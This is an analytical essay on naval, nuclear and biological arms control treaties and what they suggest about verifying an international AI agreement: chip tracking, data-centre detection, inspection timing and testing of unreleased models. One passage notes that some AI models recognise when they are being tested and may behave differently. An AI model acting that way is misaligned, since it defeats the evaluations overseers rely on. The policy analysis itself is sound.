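Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives these limits in the final treaty, in tons:

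| | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each country had to report when it started and finished a new ship, along with the ship's dimensions and displacement. Hiding a whole battleship would have been hard, because building one took years in a large shipyard.

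### Reading the other side's cables

Hughes had a rare advantage because Herbert Yardley's codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic cables. Yardley ran a secret bureau in New York, disguised as a company that compiled commercial codes. On 28 November, his staff intercepted Tokyo's list of fallback positions. Its delegates were to seek 10:7, then 10:6.5, then 10:6 with the *Mutsu* and a limit on Pacific fortifications, and to avoid a plain 10:6 if possible.

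In Fearon's terms, Hughes no longer had to guess how long Japan would hold out. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says the decrypts helped the negotiators press Japan towards its minimum position but were of "mixed importance" overall. Markle thinks they mostly confirmed what Hughes had already decided. The American ambassador in Tokyo was also reporting that the Japanese government wanted an agreement and would not support Katō if he took an extreme position.

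Newspaper readers could also have guessed much of this from dispatches now in the Papers Past archive. *Naval Ratio*, a Tokyo dispatch in a New Zealand newspaper of September 1921, linked the ratio Japan could accept to American plans for fortifying Guam and Manila. Another dispatch, dated 3 December, reported that Tokyo had told Katō to accept Hughes's ratio and seek limits on fortifications. The decrypts probably made Hughes more confident in holding out for 10:6, but they did not create Japan's reasons for accepting it.

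### How the treaties came apart

The Washington treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at eight inches, but it did not cap the number of cruisers. Hughes had left smaller warships for later, and the powers failed to agree on them. Navies soon began building cruisers up to the limit. In 1927 the United States and Britain met Japan in Geneva to extend the treaty to cruisers. Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes, while the Americans wanted fewer and larger ones. The conference failed even though neither country seriously expected to fight the other or accused it of planning to cheat.

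They succeeded in London in 1930. The new treaty, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces, extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. It also limited the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan could have 12 heavy cruisers to America's 18, and the Americans agreed to build their last three slowly enough that Japan would keep more than 70% of America's heavy cruiser strength until 1936. Many Japanese officers were furious that civilian leaders had overruled the naval staff. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year.

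Meanwhile the real balance was moving away from the agreed one. Hughes had urged the United States to build up to its treaty limits, but it did not, while Japan built nearly everything it was allowed. By 1934 Japan's navy had less to fear from ending the limits than Katō had in 1921, and it demanded full equality. Japan had also seized Manchuria in 1931 and wanted a free hand in China. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. It walked out of another London conference in January 1936, and the limits on total tonnage expired at the end of that year. (Britain, France and the United States signed a further treaty in 1936, but it limited only the size and guns of individual ships.)

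Japan's navy hoped to make up for smaller numbers with better ships. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old treaty limit. The navy's planners reasoned that the Americans would hesitate to build a comparable ship because it would not fit through the Panama Canal.

Katō had been more accurate about how a race would go. In 1940 Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the American fleet. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to around 30% by 1944. This expected decline and the American oil embargo gave them a reason to attack while they still had a chance. Any promise by the United States not to exploit its coming superiority would have faced the commitment problem.

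### Battleships compared with AI

Battleships had no civilian economic value. Scrapping them put some shipyard workers out of a job, but it saved governments money and left the rest of the economy untouched. A freeze on AI would mean giving up medicines, software and growth as well as military power. Based on RAND's optimistic simulation, giving up the extra growth from AI agents for a year would cost about 3.6% of output. A month of testing before release would cost far less, so safety requirements are easier to reconcile with economic interests than a complete freeze.

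The difference also makes AI harder to define in a treaty. The Washington treaty let countries keep merchant ships but, with minor exceptions, forbade preparing them in peacetime to carry guns. An AI model that helps a company find flaws in its own software may also help an army find flaws in an enemy's, and the model has no equivalent of a gun mount to show which use its owner intends.

Tonnage was a good enough measure of naval power for governments to bargain over. Compute is the closest equivalent for AI, since advanced chips are expensive and large data centres are hard to hide. But better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same chips. If governments limited only compute, competition would probably shift to algorithms, much as it shifted from battleships to cruisers. (How well anyone could check compliance is a separate question.)

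Hughes could also make a sacrifice that his rivals could see. The treaty required each country to make its surplus ships unfit for combat within six months and finish disposing of them within eighteen. A replacement ship would take years to build. An AI company that deleted its model weights could keep a copy on a few drives, and its rivals could not easily find out. Giving up chips or data centres would be more convincing, but the company also earns money from them.

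The speed of AI development also makes withdrawal more dangerous. Two years' notice gave the other naval powers time to react, because a battleship took longer than that to build. When rivals' best models are only seven months apart, two years is enough for the follower to overtake the leader. A state that secretly broke an AI agreement might not give notice.

If Fearon is right, the terms of shorter agreements would be less contentious, because neither side would be accepting an unfavourable balance for long. The Washington powers did something similar by planning a conference after eight years to consider new technology. However, an agreement that is about to expire gives each side a reason to prepare for the next race.

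Agreement is easier in one respect for AI than it was for battleships, because racing to build AI endangers the racer itself. In Fearon's example, doubling each side's yearly loss from having no agreement from 5 to 10 cuts the average standoff from one year to six months, at a 10% discount rate. Fear of catastrophe can have this effect only if both governments share it. If only one does, the other can hold out for better terms.

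## Verifying that a rival is keeping an AI agreement

Once two rivals have agreed on limits, each has to verify that the other is keeping them, by means that range from spying to inspections that both sides accept. The powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty managed without inspectors because a battleship is very hard to hide. Much of what an AI agreement would limit is easier to hide, and a state that lets its rival's inspectors search for it risks giving away other secrets.

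### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspections that detect cheating can also expose military weaknesses. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because an honest state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors in. But inspectors looking for banned weapons at a military base may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to let inspectors see enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that their own government would rather exploit what they learned than keep the deal (the security requirement).

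Suppose state A inspects state B, and keeping the deal is worth 50 to A.

| What A may inspect | Chance of detecting cheating | What A expects from attacking B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 40 |
| Declared sites | 50% | 46 |
| Any site at any time | 90% | 55 |

If a 40% chance of detection deters B, inspecting the declared sites is enough for A and safe for B. If cheating tempts B so much that deterring it takes 70%, A must be able to inspect any site, but then A would rather attack. B can foresee this, so it keeps the inspectors out and there is no deal. (In Coe and Vaynman's model, the attack can also stand for sanctions or an arms race.)

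Coe and Vaynman prove that two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, if inspections revealed nothing of military use. With perfect monitoring, cheating would leave the other state no worse off than if they had never signed. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's objection that breakout from an AI agreement would be too easy. Easy breakout rules out an agreement only if good enough monitoring is unavailable or too dangerous to accept.

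Iraq is a clear example of how verification can fail. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies could not tell that Iraq had stopped, because it had deceived them before and they had learned of some of its earlier work only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to end programmes that no longer existed.

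The two requirements are harder to meet together when the banned activity is small, quick, possible at many sites or similar to civilian work, and when the sites where it could happen hold other secrets. For example, a ban on producing bomb fuel needs inspectors at a few large plants, while a ban on turning that fuel into bombs could need them at many military bases.

### Where AI falls on two scales

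*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 weapons technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how much else inspectors will see. The table gives the findings for each combination, with examples.

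| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since the 1970s) | Agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear fuel production) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones) |

An agreement can become easier or harder to verify as the technology it covers changes. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme as for its missiles, so the United States demanded inspections as part of a proposed missile freeze. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and space rockets looked visibly different. The two governments then limited missiles without inspections. For space technology, verification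 became harder. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

Vaynman and Volpe also place AI in the dead zone. They expect that inspectors will be unable to tell military AI from civilian AI without examining its inner workings, and that states will refuse such access because they will use the same methods throughout their armies and industries.

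Vaynman and Volpe's argument is strong against a ban on military AI, but weaker against a limit on the size of all training runs. Inspectors would then have to tell large runs from small ones, which is easier than telling military runs from civilian ones. But they would still be inside buildings that hold model weights, customers' data and perhaps military work, so the security requirement would remain hard to meet. The prediction about AI also goes beyond the data, because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, yet they describe AI itself as an "enabling technology".

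States might do better to restrict what rivals do with AI than what AI they possess. The victim of a cyberattack can observe the attack without inspecting anyone's models. But such a rule can be enforced only after the damage is done, so it is of little use against an irreversible loss of control.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

New chip production is the easiest thing to check, because very few companies can make the chips. Only ASML builds the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. A state could steal chips in transit, but they think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now. If tracking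 failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips.

Inspectors would then have to check that the chips stay where their owners say they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates in-person visits as established but invasive. A newer and less invasive method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer, unless another device responds in its place.

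Chips that companies sold before the agreement are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, but it searched public sources for large sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

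Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about ten megawatts of power, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site of that size holds roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of compute. A state could evade satellites by spreading its chips over many smaller buildings. Inspectors would then depend on sales records, building permits, spies and whistleblowers, all of which reveal less about small sites than about large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous AI comes to require less compute, finding hidden chips will become impossible sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known ones will.

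### Training runs and research on algorithms

Once inspectors have located a data centre, they still need to know what its chips are doing. They could measure its power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared training run and check that they get the same result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The recording would be raw evidence of how the owner used the compute, but researchers have yet to build the checks needed to prove compliance from it. Until then, an owner might pass off a forbidden training run as permitted work, or move it to undeclared chips.

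Koopmanschap and Barten think existing proposals could control a known data centre, because inspectors could always insist on switching it off and then check that it stayed off. That would stop a forbidden run, but also everything else the data centre does. They assess only technical feasibility, not whether a government would admit the inspectors, which is where Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to fail.

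Research on algorithms is much harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, which is under a thousandth of the capacity of a ten-megawatt site. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world.

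Scher, who has helped draft a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, lists 28 measures that could help enforce limits on research. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering, both old methods, are the most useful against secret projects. An agreement could offer whistleblowers money and grant asylum to them and their families. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but he calls this speculative. A law would also do little to deter a government that was running a secret project itself.

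Scher favours automated checks for companies that declare their work. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research, so that human inspectors never saw the company's other secrets. This could ease the conflict between transparency and security. But inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code, and that the system was competent and could not be tricked or sabotaged. Tools for finding bugs in code are already common, but nobody has adapted them to check treaty compliance.

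A discovery made on hidden chips is worth less if its owner cannot use it on a large scale. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code on every large registered cluster for new methods, which would keep a secret project from using its discoveries there. A secret project would also need more chips to test its methods properly, because some of the most important past innovations gave different results at large scale than in small experiments. But the inspections would not stop a violator that also has a large hidden data centre.

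Scher finds that governments could introduce whistleblower schemes, interviews and traditional intelligence gathering fairly quickly, but that monitoring what chips do requires substantial further research. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Automation could make it worse, because once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will still need chips but not human experts, who might reveal it.

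### How quickly inspectors must find a violation

Inspectors have to find a violation while the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's model of the takeoff period to a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

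Suppose both countries pause, doing only safety research, while their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts cheating a year later, it has four times as much compute and needs only 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader could not tell from comparing the two countries' declared models that it has less time to react, because the gap between them has not changed. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would do so in time if the follower cheated from the first day, but not if it started a year later.

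In Gan's example, a kept agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a breakout that the rival fails to answer in time 3.2. If the inspectors catch a violator in time, its rival resumes development and both end up in the race. Let p be the chance that this happens. Cheating does not pay if

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, so p ≥ 0.32.

The table gives the average detection times needed to keep p at 32%. These can be longer than the catch-up time because inspectors need to catch only about one violation in three before it succeeds.

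| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Faster detection costs more, and each country will pay no more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost would let the agreement last 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement could last only 10.9 months.

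The 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. A government that feared permanent subjection would probably insist on cutting that to 10%. In this example, doing so at the start of the pause would require each country to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement under Gan's main assumption about the cost of monitoring.

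Gan's values for the payoffs and the burden of monitoring are illustrative, and the dates depend heavily on them. When he uses the risks from his own takeoff scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement is workable only from about the sixth month to the tenth. Before then, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join so dangerous a race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, although in his simulation the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after its pause ended. He counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspections might reveal.

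His conclusion that inspectors must become faster during a pause is more reliable than the dates, as long as compute keeps growing. In his equations, inspectors would not have to keep getting faster if the pause also froze the number of chips.

### Unreleased models and safety practices

Inspectors with access to a developer's unreleased models can test them, and an unexplained jump in ability would suggest forbidden research or undeclared compute. But inspectors cannot test a model they do not know about, and some models now recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. According to Scher, nobody can yet reliably predict how much a given amount of compute or research should improve a model, so a surprising score can justify an investigation but cannot prove a violation. Testers can also show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that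 it lacks one.

Rival states would find it hard to give outside testers access to their unreleased models, because a model's abilities may be what its owner wants to hide. A tester who found that a model could break into a certain kind of network would learn something of military value.

Inspectors could check whether a developer followed its own stated safety practice by reading its records, interviewing staff and requiring several employees from different departments to sign a statement that it had complied. They could also work at the developer full-time, as American inspectors have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. These methods are ready to use and can establish that a test took place on a certain date and that managers saw the result, but not whether the test was any good. A determined developer could also falsify records or choose its signatories carefully.

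Nuclear inspectors can often check compliance with an instrument. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no comparable measurement can detect harmful behaviour by AI before it happens. Researchers are trying to explain how models work by examining their internal computations, but they have no method whose results all experts would accept.

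A limit of 100,000 chips can work between governments that distrust each other in a way that a ban on unsafe models cannot. If two teams of inspectors count the chips and their totals differ by 2%, the governments can lower the limit by 2% to allow for the error. If the teams disagree about whether a model is safe, the governments can't make a similar adjustment, and each may suspect the other of cheating even when both are honest.

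Negotiators could define a safety standard as a quantity, such as 30 days of testing or a quarter of all compute spent on safety research. Inspectors could check both amounts, but a developer could fill the 30 days with easy tests and spend the compute on "safety research" that mainly makes its models more capable. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both countries do the same safety research and inspectors can tell whether the follower's research is real.

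## Nuclear and biological arms control as precedents

No rival states have yet had to enforce an AI agreement, but governments have faced similar problems with nuclear and biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for about forty years before they let each other's inspectors into missile bases. They also signed a ban on biological weapons that included no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale.

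### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that the country's lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

A State Department committee asked a group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how to bring atomic energy under international control. They concluded that inspections would not be enough. Their plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still run power plants under licence. Because only the Authority could lawfully carry out dangerous work, inspectors could treat such work by anyone else as a violation without having to guess its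 purpose.

The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would be left holding all of them if the arrangement collapsed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that this was meant to reassure governments that feared such a collapse.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on including enforcement. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he estimated that a country could have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no member of the Security Council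 could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then work out how to check compliance. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as an early step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process, having given up little. The table shows what each country would have had if the agreement had collapsed after its first step.

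| First step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Survey (Baruch) | Bombs, bomb plants and knowledge of Soviet resources | No bomb, and fewer secrets |
| Disarmament (Gromyko) | No bombs, but the plants and people to make more | A secret bomb programme with no inspectors |

Each government had chosen an order in which the other took most of the risk. The veto attracted more attention, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be a threat of war, and other countries could make that threat whatever the Security Council decided.

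The order of the steps was only one obstacle. In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring in the ban and the controls at the same time, but the two sides still did not agree. Another obstacle was that the Americans would know how to build a bomb under any timetable. If an agreement broke down, they could rebuild theirs quickly, while the Soviet Union might need years to make its first. Under the plan, Stalin would have had to accept that disadvantage for as long as the agreement lasted.

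Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Such a late recollection is weak evidence, but a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides much the same in October 1946, when he said that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Stalin did approve a proposal for international inspection that November, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union looked as if it opposed any verification, but the proposal would have left the veto in place.

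On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it never took effect. The combined American and Soviet arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had so many problems that they would have failed anyway. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. If Stalin preferred an arms race to any deal that left the Americans ahead, the two sides were in deadlock. The United States could have tested this only by offering to share its knowledge first, and it had little reason to do so if it thought Stalin would take the knowledge and build the bomb.

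### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and its first intercontinental missile in August 1957. That October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. Americans could see that Soviet rockets worked, but they did not know how many the Soviet Union had. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so intelligence analysts relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. In 1958 they thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years.

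By 1961 the Soviet Union had deployed only about four intercontinental missiles. The first model was enormous and took hours to prepare for launch, so the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to wait for a better one, while boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1955 the Soviet government had rejected Open Skies, an American proposal to let each country photograph the other from the air. Open Skies would have corrected the American overestimate of Soviet missiles but also revealed how weak Soviet forces were, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

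The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960, and by September 1961 American analysts had cut their estimate of the Soviet arsenal to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missiles. By then John F. Kennedy had won an election in which he attacked the Eisenhower administration for letting a "missile gap" open. The gap was in America's favour, but Kennedy's government still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

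An overestimate of Soviet forces helped start the American missile build-up of the 1960s, but domestic politics kept it going after analysts had corrected the mistake. Kennedy sped up the missile programmes in early 1961, when the intelligence was still unclear. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles later, when he knew that the Soviet Union was far behind. The air force had wanted several times as many, and a much lower number would have been hard to get through Congress. McNamara's claim in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal with better information about Soviet plans is therefore only partly convincing.

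Better information also had drawbacks. In October 1961 the American government announced that it was well ahead in nuclear weapons, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. The next year he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the long-range ones he lacked, and this brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The Soviet Union then built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by the end of the decade.

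This episode complicates the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. The leader raced because it did not know how far ahead it was. The follower then took an enormous risk, partly because the gap had become public knowledge.

### SALT I, the ABM Treaty and multiple warheads

By 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union had about the same number of intercontinental missiles, and each had satellites to count the other's. They began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that November and signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972.

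The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences. A defence can make a nuclear rival less secure, because the defended country might strike first and hope to shoot down the rival's few surviving missiles. The rival would build more missiles to get through the defence, and both sides would pay for an arms race that made neither safer. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

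The other agreement, SALT I, froze missile launchers for five years at roughly the number each country had already built or begun building, much as Hughes had proposed for battleships. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The Americans accepted the smaller number partly because they had more bombers and better missiles.

Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its weapons from them. Analysts could count silos, which had to be dug in the open, and missile submarines in the shipyards, but they could not see how many warheads each missile carried.

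In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that can each hit a different target. In the talks that year, the Americans offered to ban MIRVs if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections, which it had always refused. The Soviets offered to ban producing and deploying MIRVs but not testing them, so that they could catch up with the American tests. As with the Baruch Plan, each side made an offer that protected its own position and that the other was likely to reject.

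MIRVs made a first strike more attractive. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it hits. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all of them destroys 800 silos, leaving its victim with 200 missiles and itself with none. If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can send two to each silo and destroy 96% of them. That takes 667 missiles, so the attacker has 333 left and its victim has 40. (Submarines at sea would survive in both cases, which is the main reason why neither country could rely on such an attack.)

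The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs about five years after the United States. Between 1972 and 1979, according to common estimates, American strategic warheads rose from under 6,000 to over 9,000, and Soviet ones roughly doubled to about 5,000. The freeze on launchers held, but competition shifted to warheads, which it did not limit, as naval competition had earlier shifted from battleships to cruisers.

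The ABM Treaty did better, partly because a missile defence needs large radars that are hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and took the radar down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew, after six months' notice, to build a national missile defence.

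### Inspectors, and the end of New START

The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections until Mikhail Gorbachev changed the policy in the 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them, including 1,846 Soviet ones. American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

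The American government at first demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. When Gorbachev seemed ready to agree, American intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers realised what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, and the government narrowed its demand. This time a democracy backed away from inspections because of what they might reveal, as Coe and Vaynman would expect.

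The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons and limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Its stricter successor, New START, signed by the two presidents in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the hosts opened its nose with a cover over each warhead, so that the inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design. Because warheads can be counted individually, these inspections solved the problem that SALT I had left unsolved.

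Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

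Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not take up the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China. Axios then reported that negotiators had discussed an informal deal to observe the limits for at least six months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that an informal extension was hard to imagine, but said both countries saw the need to start talks as soon as possible. The two countries did agree to restore high-level military contacts.

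The talks had still not begun in late September, when Peskov said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

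China stays out because its arsenal is much smaller. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at about 600 warheads, and Russia has roughly nine times as many. A freeze would make China's inferiority permanent, and the United States does not want an equal limit because it would let China build up. This dispute has now also ended the limits the United States and Russia had with each other. A leader and a follower in AI would have the same dispute over the terms of a freeze.

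There is no good public evidence yet on whether the two countries have exceeded the old limits, or by how much. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 1,796 deployed Russian warheads and 1,770 American ones in January 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. Those totals do not show that either country broke the treaty, because the institute includes weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead. Future estimates will be less certain because the treaty's expiry ended a long-standing source of official data, as Kurir's *NUKLEARNO ORUŽJE JE RASPOREĐENO!* notes. In March the Trump administration announced a review of its nuclear programme that includes the option of a larger arsenal, according to Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*.

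### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a month before the US-Soviet nuclear arms agreements in Moscow, and it took effect in 1975. It bans making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work on vaccines and other defences against them. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

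The United States accepted a ban without inspections because President Richard Nixon had already ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers saw little use for germ weapons in a country with nuclear weapons, and they did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap alternative. If germ weapons really were useless, nobody would have much reason to cheat. Inspection would also have been very difficult, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

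The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian pharmaceutical research centres. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director before he moved to the United States, said he had long believed the Americans had a secret programme too. He changed his mind only when he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991. Inspections could therefore have removed one Soviet motive for cheating, though probably not the only one.

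In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and some leading American scientists found the meat explanation plausible.

Proof came from people inside the country. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian scientists then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the accident, and that animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Two Russian pathologists had also hidden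 tissue samples, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

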